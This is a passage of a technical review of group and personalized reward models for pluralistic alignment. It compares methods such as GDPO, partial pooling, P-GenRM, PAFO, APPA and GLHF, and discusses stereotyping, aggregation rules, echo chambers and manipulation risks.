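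Named attributes could help describe what these methods learn. Researchers could run PrefPalette's predictors on the texts that each cluster prefers and rejects, and report which attributes differ. They could also use the attribute scores as PAL's axes. A community would then have a preferred level of formality, humour and other attributes, which its members could read and correct. A new community would need only enough votes to place it among the prototypes.

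Using only named properties would probably reduce accuracy, since they can miss a lot, as the story criteria of Spangher and colleagues showed. Adding a text encoding, as in PrefPalette, would recover much of the lost accuracy, but members could then correct only part of what determines the score.

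## Differences between a group and its members

Even an accurate profile of a community can be wrong about many of its members. Suppose 70% of members prefer blunt answers to gentle ones, and everybody votes. The blunt answer wins every time, so a model that always predicts the blunt answer has 100% preference accuracy on the vote outcomes. It is still wrong for 30% of the members, and the vote totals don't show whether these are the same people every time.

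### Why model groups at all?

The main reason to model a group rather than each of its members is that few people supply enough choices to train a reward model of their own. If a person's true rate of choosing blunt answers is 70%, an estimate from ten of their choices has a standard error of 14 percentage points. An estimate of a community's rate from 10,000 independent choices has a standard error of about half a point.

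A developer can also build a group model from vote totals, without a record of what each person liked. The model then gives the developer a starting point for new users, when their group may be all that the developer knows about them.

The danger is the ecological fallacy, described by Robinson in 1950, of inferring a person's view from their group's average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from content moderation. White annotators may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't mean every white annotator is.

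### Does group membership predict individual judgements?

Orlikowski and colleagues tested this on 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 people gave to online comments. Their baseline model had a shared text encoder and a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's labels. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. A third had the same extra layers, but the researchers shuffled people between the groups at random.

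These are some of the F1 scores, averaged over toxic and non-toxic labels (the maximum is 100):

| Annotators | Individual layers only | With real groups | With shuffled groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

None of the differences were statistically significant. The youngest group's one-point gain also appeared with shuffled groups, so it probably had nothing to do with age.

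However, the baseline had already learned from about 17 labels per person. The experiment therefore shows that knowing someone's demographic group adds little when their own labels are available, but not that it is useless without them. The paper notes that group characteristics can still serve as base rates.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) then tested a model on annotators who were not in its training data. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 annotators had given 147,297 ratings of texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with the kind of output layer that reward models use. The model received the text alone, or the text with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

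For new texts rated by familiar annotators, the demographic information helped somewhat and the ID helped much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the ID alone. For new annotators, none of these options was noticeably better than using the text alone.

This is puzzling because a model that had learned how, say, older women rate comments should be able to apply that knowledge to other older women. Orlikowski and colleagues found the explanation by comparing annotators with rare and common profiles. In the offensiveness data, 17 annotators were white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was an Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree. The demographic information helped mainly with people whose combination of attributes was unique, because the model was using it to identify individuals.

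Some of the datasets are small for this purpose. The offensiveness model was tested on new people after training on data from only 183, which isn't many for finding patterns across four characteristics. The sentiment model was trained on data from 1,036 people and did no better, although that study had recruited only people over 50.

All the annotators in the 2023 and 2025 studies were from the United States, and the groups were broad demographic ones. People often join subreddits because they like what gets posted there, so membership may be a better guide to their tastes than demographic group, though Reddit's vote totals can't show whether it is.

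### Modelling the spread of views

One response is to stop treating the group as having a single preference. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduces Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), which trains a language model to express a group's different views in proportion to how common they are in the group.

GDPO splits the writing of an answer into two steps. The model first picks a belief b, meaning a degree of agreement with some position, and then writes an answer y that expresses it:

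P(y given x) = sum over b of P(b given x) × P(y given b and x)

One part of GDPO's training loss penalizes any difference between the model's probabilities for the beliefs and the shares of the group that hold them. The other part is DPO with the belief included in the input. In ordinary DPO, the labels "A preferred to B" and "B preferred to A" push the model in opposite directions, and it learns the more common one. In GDPO, the two labels come with different beliefs, so the model can learn both.

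Yao and colleagues used real opinion polls from three countries and had GPT-3.5 write conversations expressing the answers. They then measured how far each model's mix of beliefs was from the poll results. These are the distances for a model with 2.8 billion parameters, where 0 would be a perfect match:

| Country | Fine-tuning on the preferred answers | DPO | GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
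| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO made the mix much worse than simple fine-tuning did, while GDPO improved it in all three countries. The second step was less successful. According to GPT-4o, the finished answer expressed the model's chosen belief only 57–59% of the time.

On a poll question about how well the European Union was responding to climate change, 56% of respondents chose "somewhat good job" and 8% chose "very bad job". The paper presents a GDPO answer calling the EU's policies "a complete failure" as evidence that the method represents minorities. A single answer can't show this, because a model with the right proportions should take that position only 8% of the time.

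GDPO needs a separate model for each group and training data with labelled beliefs. It also doesn't identify what any particular user wants. In the community where 70% prefer blunt answers, a model that is blunt 70% of the time and gentle 30% of the time, at random, will match a member's taste in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. A model that is always blunt would match 70%, but members who want gentle answers would never get them, while the random model would give them gentle answers 30% of the time. GDPO makes more sense for simulating a survey or showing the range of opinion than for a personal assistant.

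### Partial pooling

For a personal assistant, a better approach is to start from the group's average and move towards the user's own record as it grows. Statisticians call this partial pooling. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends it for subgroups with little data, provided that researchers state their assumptions, and the same method works for a person within a group:

estimate = (n × user's own rate + k × group's rate) / (n + k)

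Here n is the number of choices observed from the user, and k is the number of personal choices that the group's average is worth. Suppose the group chooses blunt answers 70% of the time, k is 10, and a new user turns out to choose them only 20% of the time:

| Choices observed | Blunt answers chosen | Weight on the user's own record, n / (n + k) | Estimated rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0% | 70% |
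| 5 | 1 | 33% | 53% |
| 20 | 4 | 67% | 37% |
| 50 | 10 | 83% | 28% |

The right value of k depends on how much members differ. If m is the group's rate and s is the standard deviation of the members' true rates, then

k = m(1 − m)/s² − 1.

With a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, k is about 10 and the estimate after five choices is 53%. With 30 points, k falls to 1.3 and the estimate to 31%. In the extreme case, where 70% of members always want blunt answers and the others never do, k is 0 and a single choice shows which kind of answer a member wants.

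So the same group average can deserve a lot of trust or almost none, and vote totals don't show which. To estimate k, a developer needs repeated choices from at least a sample of members, which gives up some of the privacy that made group models attractive. The formula also assumes the user is a typical member. On Reddit, the group's rate comes from the people who vote, so it could be wrong for someone who only reads.

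Partial pooling could also work on a list of attribute weights. For example, a user's weight for humour would start at the community's weight and shift as evidence about that user comes in. PrefPalette has no fixed weights to start from, so this would need a simpler model.

### Starting from similar users

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from users with similar tastes, whatever group they belong to. Its reward model writes out its reasoning. It uses three of a user's past choices to draft a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria, then scores each response against them. The criteria change with the question. For one PRISM participant, the model weighted "factuality" at 20 out of 100 for a music recommendation, but for a question about moral responsibility it weighted "factuality and nuance" at 25 and added "philosophical engagement" at 15. A person's preferences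 vary too, so a fixed personal profile can be wrong for the same reason as a group profile.

The system also clusters the descriptions into 50 user types, called prototypes. To score a response for somebody, it finds their nearest prototype and selects the most similar users there. The final score is

average of m scores based on the user's own history + average of n scores based on similar users' histories.

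Unlike in partial pooling, the two averages always count equally, however much is known about the user.

Zhang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter version on conversations from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous chatbots. The benchmark's creators chose users whose data looked suitable for personalization, so the gains may be smaller for typical users.

| Basis for the score | Chatbot Arena (131 users) | PRISM (720 users) |
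| --- | --- | --- |
| One standard reward model for everybody | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| User's own history, scored once | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| Own history, scored 16 times | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| Own history, scored 32 times | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| Own history 16 times, plus 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| Own history 16 times, plus 16 similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |

Similar users were a poor substitute for the user. On PRISM, relying on them alone was worse than using one model for everybody. Eight of them added 1.4 to 2.1 points to 16 scores based on the user's own history, but 32 such scores did almost as well without them. With 16 similar users, accuracy fell below that of a single score, perhaps because the additional users were less similar. (The standard errors are about 1.4 to 2.1 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.6 to 0.9 on PRISM, so only the larger differences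 mean much.)

Demographic information helped even less. When ordinary Llama models were prompted to judge PRISM responses, adding the user's demographics raised accuracy by less than a point, while adding the user's past choices raised it by three to four points.

The results with very short histories may be the most useful for deciding how much to trust a group. On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM's accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth made no difference. With one or two, it did worse than the standard reward model that treats everyone alike. Partial pooling should prevent this by keeping the estimate close to the average until there is enough evidence to move away from it.

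PAL, the prototype method that did well with ten comparisons per person on artificial labels, reached only 57% on both datasets.

### Users with rare preferences

Personalized reward models share most of their parameters between users, so common preferences can still dominate training. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni et al., 2026) tested whether minority users get worse predictions as a result. "Minority" here means people with rare preferences, whatever their demographic background.

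All the users were simulated. The first dataset, PersonalLLM, had 100 users, each with preferences made by mixing the scores of ten existing reward models. The minority was the 15% of users whose choices the others agreed with least. In the second dataset, DSP, 500 users each preferred one of five writing styles. Of these users, 60% preferred an academic style, 25% preferred a business style, and 5% preferred each of the three minority styles.

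| Reward model | PersonalLLM: minority | PersonalLLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, not personalized | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL, personalized | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO, personalized | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF, personalized | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF with extra weight on minority data | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
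| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Every model served the minority worse than the majority, but the effect of personalization varied by method. P-RLHF, which learns an embedding for each user, helped the minority a great deal, while VPL and GPO, which infer a user's preferences from examples, barely helped or did harm.

PAFO makes its correction in three stages. It first trains a P-RLHF model on all users, then trains a copy further on the minority's data to make a specialist. Finally, it trains a single model to reproduce the first model's predictions for majority users and the specialist's predictions for minority users, while also training it on the actual labels. During training, developers need to know which users belong to the minority, but they don't need this information when the model is in use.

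The specialist alone scored 82.7% for the DSP minority but only 49.4% for the majority. PAFO kept some of the specialist's advantage for the minority, scoring nearly five points higher than P-RLHF on both datasets, with no loss for the majority. On PersonalLLM, however, that gain was only 14 of 300 test pairs, and PAFO's lead over simply giving minority data more weight was five pairs. The gap between minority and majority on PersonalLLM also remained large, at 16 points.

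Zhao and colleagues did no human evaluation, and they made the minorities' tastes unusually distinct, so these results don't show how large the problem is among real people. P-GenRM's results on PRISM are more reassuring. Accuracy averaged over its user types was 65.2%, almost the same as the average over all pairs, so small types did about as well as large ones overall. Accuracy for individual types ranged from 58% to 75%, although some types had very few pairs.

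### When a prior becomes a stereotype

A language model can respond to the name of a group without having learned anything from its members. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate texts, first with no instruction about identity and then as a member of a stated group. They compared the resulting changes with real differences between annotators, using three of the five datasets from *Beyond Demographics*. Here are some results on a scale from 0 to 1:

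| Task and group | Group's real difference from the average annotator | Average change in instruction-tuned models' ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offensiveness, Black annotators | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness, women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness, Asian annotators | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Politeness, Black annotators | +0.028 | +0.003 |

The models exaggerated one difference, showed another that didn't exist, reversed a third and almost missed the last. Telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a Black annotator made its offensiveness ratings less like those of Black annotators than they were without that instruction. In base models, which have had no instruction tuning, this kind of instruction moved ratings closer to every group's on average. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suspect that instruction tuning is a source of the problem.

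Reward models trained on a community's votes are less exposed to this because they learn from what people chose. But where votes are scarce, as in ComPRed's smallest subreddits, the reward model may rely mostly on what the base model already associates with the community's name.

Better average scores can also hide stereotyping. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that demographic profiles improved models' match with human values by pulling answers towards the centre of the group rather than by capturing individuals. Replacing the profile with the user's past conversations partly reversed this pull.

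A group feature is a reasonable prior for a person if it comes from members' actual choices and improves predictions for members the model hasn't seen. The demographic features in *Beyond Demographics* did not improve those predictions, and nobody seems to have tested whether subreddit features do. Even a good prior should have less influence as the person makes more choices. A group feature becomes a stereotype when it leads the model to predict differences that the group doesn't show, or when it keeps outweighing the person's own choices.

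The best answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a new member of the blunt community asks about a bereavement, and giving a blunt answer to somebody who wanted a gentle one does five times as much harm as giving a gentle answer to somebody who wanted a blunt one. The expected harm is then 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for a blunt answer and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for a gentle one. The developer should choose the gentle answer, even if the member really does have a 70% chance of wanting a blunt one.

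## What group rewards contribute to pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems reflect differing human values instead of one averaged preference. Group reward models can help by predicting what each group likes. Developers still have to decide what a system should do when groups disagree, and when it should refuse to give a group what it likes.

### Three forms of pluralism

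*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* separates three goals, using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

| Form | What the system should do | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overton pluralism | Present the range of views that people support, such as expanding the streets, expanding them with exemptions, or changing nothing | Does the answer cover those views without adding ones that nobody holds? |
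| Steerable pluralism | Answer from a specified perspective, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility | Does the answer match independent evidence about that perspective? |
| Distributional pluralism | Give each view as often as people hold it, for example 50%, 30% and 20% of the time | Do the frequencies match those in the population? |

To produce an Overton answer, a developer could generate many replies, select the one that each group's reward model scores highest, and present the selected replies together. But these might all express the same view in different styles, such as a formal case for car-free streets and a joke in favour of them. PrefPalette's attributes describe tone and values, which don't reveal what policy a reply supports. The reward models also can't add a view that none of the replies expresses. If people hold four views and an answer presents five, including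 only three of those four, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity is 3/5. Calculating either figure requires a list of the views people hold, which a reward model doesn't supply.

Few researchers have pursued Overton pluralism for separate groups. In the survey, 29 studies specify both a goal and whose preferences count. Four of them pursue Overton pluralism, and all four treat the population as a whole.

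Distributional pluralism requires the share of people who hold each view, which PrefPalette doesn't provide. If it gives one comment a 70% chance of beating another, that is the estimated probability that the comment wins the vote, not the share of members who prefer it. Even a model that gets the overall share right can be wrong about each group. In the survey's example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose an option, so a model that swaps the two figures still gets the correct overall share of 50%.

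Steering is the best fit, because a group reward model already scores answers for a particular group. To test whether steering works, researchers can compare the model's answers with the group's real answers, both with and without the instruction to follow the group:

improvement = D(P₀, H) − D(P₁, H)

H is the distribution of the group's answers, P₀ and P₁ are the model's distributions before and after steering, and D measures the distance between two distributions. If the distance between the model's distribution and the group's falls from 0.30 to 0.20, the improvement is 0.10. If steering makes the model caricature the group, its answers change a lot but the distance may grow. The survey also recommends including questions on which groups agree, to catch models that show false differences between them.

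Li and colleagues tested only whether PrefPalette predicts votes on human-written comments, and didn't train a language model on its scores. Such training pushes a model toward high-scoring text, which may be very unlike the Reddit comments that the reward model learned from, so 85% accuracy on such comments doesn't guarantee good results. The closest evidence comes from ComPO, whose language models learned from community votes without named attributes. A direct test would train one language model on PrefPalette's scores and another on scores from the version without attributes, then ask community members to compare the models' answers.

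### One set of rewards for all three

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes learning several reward functions, each with a weight. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer that response. For example, if three functions have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first and last score response A above response B, then the set is calibrated on this pair if 70% of people prefer A.

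Developers would train a separate language model on each function. They could then show all the models' answers (Overton), choose the model that suits the user (steerable), or pick a model at random according to the weights (distributional). Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of functions needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error in the predicted shares, so halving the permitted error requires at most about twice as many functions.

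In their experiments, these sets had a lower calibration error than any single reward function could achieve. A single function is easy to beat because it always predicts that either everybody or nobody prefers a response, so its squared error is at least 0.16 on a pair that splits people 60 to 40.

The method needs no group labels, only the share of annotators who preferred each response. But many different populations can produce the same shares, so the learned functions may not correspond to real groups. PrefPalette, by contrast, uses real communities but doesn't record how their members' views divide.

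### Combining several groups' scores

Sometimes groups have to share one answer, such as the default reply of a public information service. Suppose two reward models score two responses:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

A has the highest average, and B has the highest minimum. Choosing by the minimum protects the worse-off group but doesn't account for how much the other group loses.

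Both rules assume that scores are comparable between groups, but Bradley–Terry scores aren't. Adding 1 to all of group 2's scores leaves its predicted preferences unchanged, but it raises A's minimum to 0.9 while B's stays at 0.5, so the minimum rule switches to A. This can happen separately for each prompt, because training only compares responses to the same prompt.

Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change the average rule's choice, but changing the size of the group's reward gap can. Here group 1 prefers A by 0.4 and group 2 prefers B by 0.3. Bradley–Terry training gives larger gaps to groups that choose more consistently. If more consistent choices doubled group 2's gap to 0.6, the average rule would switch to B, even if nobody in the group cared more than before.

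Developers could remove the constants by scoring every response relative to a shared reference response. They could also convert each score to the probability that the group prefers the response to the reference, which lies between 0 and 1 for every group, but neither step measures how much a group would benefit from getting the response it prefers.

### Tests of aggregation rules

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) compared several aggregation rules in a federated system, where each group keeps its data and sends only scores to a central server. The groups were countries in Pew Research surveys. A small language model, Gemma 2 2B, predicted how people would answer a survey question, either as percentages or as a ranking of the options. Each country's reward measured how close the prediction was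 to that country's answers.

They tested the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule that favours groups the model has served badly. The adaptive rule keeps a running average h of each group's past rewards and gives the group the weight

α = exp((1 − h) / 0.1) / (sum of the same term over all groups).

The combined reward is then

log(average over groups of exp(αr)),

where r is the group's reward for the current answer. In the example above, suppose the running averages are 0.7 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 2. Their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so A gets 0.14, B gets 0.27, and the rule chooses B. With equal running averages, A gets 0.29 and B gets 0.25, so it chooses A.

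If the groups' rewards are nearly equal, the rule switches to the plain average. The measure of equality is a fairness index, 1 / (1 + (standard deviation / mean)²), averaged over the questions. The index is 0.71 for A's scores and 1 for B's.

In the 2025 study, the switch happened at an index of 0.9. With two of the reward measures for percentages, the index was already 0.97 or 0.98 before reinforcement learning began. The adaptive rule was therefore probably the same as the average for most of training, which would explain why the two rules' results mostly match to two decimal places.

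The rules differed more for rankings. With a reward based on how many options were in the right position, the adaptive rule had a mean score of 0.61 across countries, compared with 0.58 for the average rule and 0.53 for the minimum rule. For the worst-served country, however, the average rule scored slightly higher than the adaptive rule (0.47 vs. 0.45). The paper's discussion gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-country score, but the results table lists this figure as the mean.

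Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, raised the threshold to 0.99 and tested three small models, adding a second dataset with demographic groups in the United States. These are the ranking results, with the mean score across groups followed by the worst group's score:

| Data and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries, Gemma 2 2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
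| Countries, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma 2 2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

APPA did best on the country data by both measures. On the US data, the minimum rule did slightly better than APPA for the worst group with two of the three models.

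APPA raises Gemma's score for its worst country from 0.434 before any fine-tuning to 0.461, a gain of 6%. The abstract's claim of up to 28% better worst-group alignment matches the first row, where APPA is compared with the average rule, which scores 0.359. That is below the original model's score because supervised training on majority answers had first lowered it to 0.329, and the average rule recovered only part of that loss.

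The results table gives no margins of error, and both training and testing used another model's predictions of each group's answers as targets. The rewards share a scale because they all measure similarity from 0 to 1. A developer would have to put PrefPalette's raw scores on a common scale before using them with APPA.

### Guarantees for each group

A chatbot with user accounts can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies how well such a system can serve each group if it learns only from comparisons.

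The measure of success is welfare, the average usefulness of the answers people receive. Comparisons don't always show which response gives higher welfare. Suppose 32% of people value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 68% value A at 0 and B at 0.25. A's average value is 0.32 and B's is 0.17. But if people choose with probability σ(4 × difference in usefulness), each response wins about half the comparisons. The people who prefer A choose it 98% of the time, while the larger group chooses B only 73% of the time because its preference is weaker.

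Distortion measures the resulting loss as the welfare a group would get from the best fixed policy divided by the welfare it actually gets. A fixed policy here applies the same probabilities for the candidate responses to everyone. At a distortion of 1.25, the group gets 80% of the welfare that the best fixed policy would give it.

Their algorithm, GLHF, learns response probabilities for every group. For each user, it mixes the probabilities of all the groups that the user belongs to, such as women and experts. After the user compares two responses, it updates the probabilities for each of those groups. One comparison per user is enough, provided there are enough users. With unlimited data, the distortion for every group is at most

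(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1),

where β measures how consistently people choose the more useful response (β was 4 in the example). The limit is about 1.1 for β = 1, 2.1 for β = 4 and 5.0 for β = 10. More consistent choices make the guarantee weaker because they contain less information about how much people care. Somebody who always chooses the better response does so whether the difference is large or tiny. The guarantee improves if a group's members agree, and the limit approaches 1 if they share a favourite response that the system is allowed to give.

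Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The algorithm received one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure welfare. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 different personas.

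| Method | Worst-group distortion, coffee | Worst-group distortion, answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF, an earlier method with one policy for everybody | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, the worst-off group did better with a random choice than with a single policy trained on everyone's comparisons. Knowing the groups clearly helped in both tests. However, these results assume perfectly consistent choices, a case the theory's guarantees don't cover. With β = 4, the coffee figures were 1.09 for GLHF with groups and 1.27 for NLHF.

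The guarantee requires developers to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. It also assumes that everyone chooses with the same β, which is doubtful if some communities vote more carefully than others. It covers only a fixed list of responses to one prompt, whereas a chatbot has to write new answers to new questions. A reward model could help extend the guarantee to those answers, but errors in its predictions would weaken the guarantee.

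### How raters and design choices change a model

Researchers have to choose raters and decide how to process their ratings before they can combine groups' scores. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on both choices. The team collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five scales, including toxicity and emotional awareness.

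Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. (These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably refer to odds rather than points on the scale.)

The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models on equal amounts of data from different groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 points higher than those trained on Black participants'.

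These results show that the choice of raters changes a model, but not that some groups give better feedback, because GPT-4o-mini scored every answer by one standard. Black users might find a model trained on Black participants' ratings more emotionally aware even if GPT-4o-mini scores it lower, but the study didn't have Black users rate the trained models.

Technical choices often mattered more:

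| How the researchers processed the toxicity ratings | Change in toxicity compared with no fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| Kept every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Kept every rating, three-point scale | −0.225 |
| Kept every rating, two-point scale | −0.198 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Used the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Used only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

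Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. That is plausible, but the methods they compared also left different amounts of data. Raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, so keeping only the unanimous ones left very few. Averaging did much better than majority voting, which is a fairer comparison because both produce one label per response. But some responses may have had no majority, since each had only about three raters on a five-point scale.

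They also compared two training methods on toxicity and emotional awareness together. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, by only 0.020. Someone could therefore recruit a balanced set of raters and still lose much of their feedback through the choice of training method.

### Hostility and falsehoods

A reward model trained on votes may learn to reward abuse or misinformation if a community upvotes them. Li and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their ethics statement, where they say upvotes may show what is popular locally rather than what is desirable. They suggest filtering the outputs afterwards. A filter can stop slurs or dangerous instructions but is less likely to catch a polite but wrong answer.

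Halpern and colleagues propose removing reward functions that disagree with the population too often, but their theorem is quite permissive. If the predicted shares are typically off by 5 percentage points and even the best single function disagrees with a random person 20% of the time, then under one reasonable setting the theorem treats a function as an outlier only if it disagrees with people more than 80% of the time. Disagreement is also a poor measure of harm, since this filter would keep a function that rewards a popular falsehood and might remove one that rewards a rare but harmless taste.

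A better safeguard is to separate the claims in an answer from its style. A developer could have a model write an accurate answer, then produce several rewrites that make the same claims, and use the group's reward model to choose among them. The choice could then be a joke instead of a formal explanation, but it couldn't be a false claim, because no candidate would contain one. Candidates this similar are a problem when researchers want to learn what people value, but here they are meant to make the same claims.

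When an r/Conservative user asked for accurate news sources, the ComPO model adapted the content of its answer by changing which sources it recommended. Adapting only the style would have meant keeping the most accurate sources and changing how the answer presented them.

Some of PrefPalette's attributes affect both style and content. Making an answer more assertive can turn "may help" into "helps", and making it shorter can remove a warning about side effects. A check on the rewrites therefore has to cover confidence and important omissions as well as the claims. Schwartz's values are even harder to check, because an answer that appeals to security and one that appeals to independence may include different true facts. For questions about values, which may have no single correct answer, the system could present the main views in a style the group likes.

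### Echo chambers and manipulation

A system that always answers from a group's perspective could keep that group's members from encountering other views. Li and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues both mention echo chambers, but neither measured the effect. Halpern and colleagues use a small number of reward functions, partly to avoid tailoring answers too closely to each person. That limits how many versions of an answer exist, but somebody could still see only one of them. Developers could also adapt only the style of answers by default and let users choose when they want a particular perspective.

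Li and colleagues warn that better preference models could help people manipulate others, such as through political messages or targeted advertising. Someone who knows that a community responds well to sarcasm and distrusts formality can write propaganda that sounds as if a member wrote it. PrefPalette's readable attributes could make this easier by suggesting what to change in a message, even though they add only 1.2 points of accuracy over an ordinary reward model, which a manipulator can already train on public votes. Telling users when a system adapts its style to their group would help them notice such manipulation, but it wouldn't stop somebody who runs their own model.

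A familiar tone can help readers understand a tax form, but it can also help sell them a bad loan. A reward model that predicts approval can't distinguish between these purposes, so developers would need separate rules for persuasion.

### Who chooses the groups and attributes?

The choice of groups can decide the outcome. In the earlier example, the average rule chose A, with 0.55 to B's 0.50. If group 2 is split into two groups with the same scores, A's average falls to (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.43, and B wins even though nobody has changed their mind. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* makes this point about giving equal weight to every group. Weighting groups by size would prevent this reversal, but subreddits overlap, so their sizes don't add up to the total population.

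Splitting a group into identical parts doesn't affect the minimum rule, but the rule gives great power to anyone who can add a small group with extreme preferences.

GLHF offers a partial solution because it allows overlapping groups, and the amount of data it needs grows only slowly with their number. A developer could therefore include every group that asks, instead of choosing between competing lists. Small groups would still be at a disadvantage, because an equally strong guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of users requires about 100 times as many users in total as one for a group that includes everybody. A model trained on Reddit would also still leave out people who have no forum or don't vote.

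Researchers chose PrefPalette's 19 attributes, and the communities had no say. Since the method works with other attributes, a community could propose its own. Developers could also publish the results for several reasonable lists of groups and attributes, so people can see which decisions depend on the choice of list.

### Can people contest or exclude an attribute?

Visible attributes should in principle let a community object to its profile. PrefPalette's weights make this difficult, because they don't show whether members like or dislike an attribute, and members can't correct them. A plain-language rubric or a fixed list of signed weights would be much easier to contest.

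A developer might also want to exclude an attribute, for example so that a medical chatbot's reward model doesn't give higher scores to answers that appeal to tradition. Deleting the tradition predictor wouldn't ensure this, because the text encoder would still process the whole answer and could learn from the votes that such appeals are popular. The conformity predictor may also detect many of the same phrases.

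Attribute dropout makes the problem worse because it trains the text encoder to work without the attribute predictors. If the developer then switches the predictors off, the model may still reward tradition, and there is no tradition predictor left to delete. Training without dropout would keep the predictors in use, but information about the attributes could still get through the text encoder.

A more reliable check is to rewrite a sample of answers to appeal more or less strongly to tradition, and see whether the final score changes. This works for any reward model, with or without visible attributes. If the score does change, the developer could add a penalty to the training loss,

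λ × (r(more traditional version) − r(less traditional version))²,

where λ sets how strongly to discourage the difference. The rewrites would need careful checking, because the penalty would also suppress anything else that changed along with tradition. It might also reduce accuracy, as equalizing scores across demographic perspectives did for Li, Fang and colleagues.
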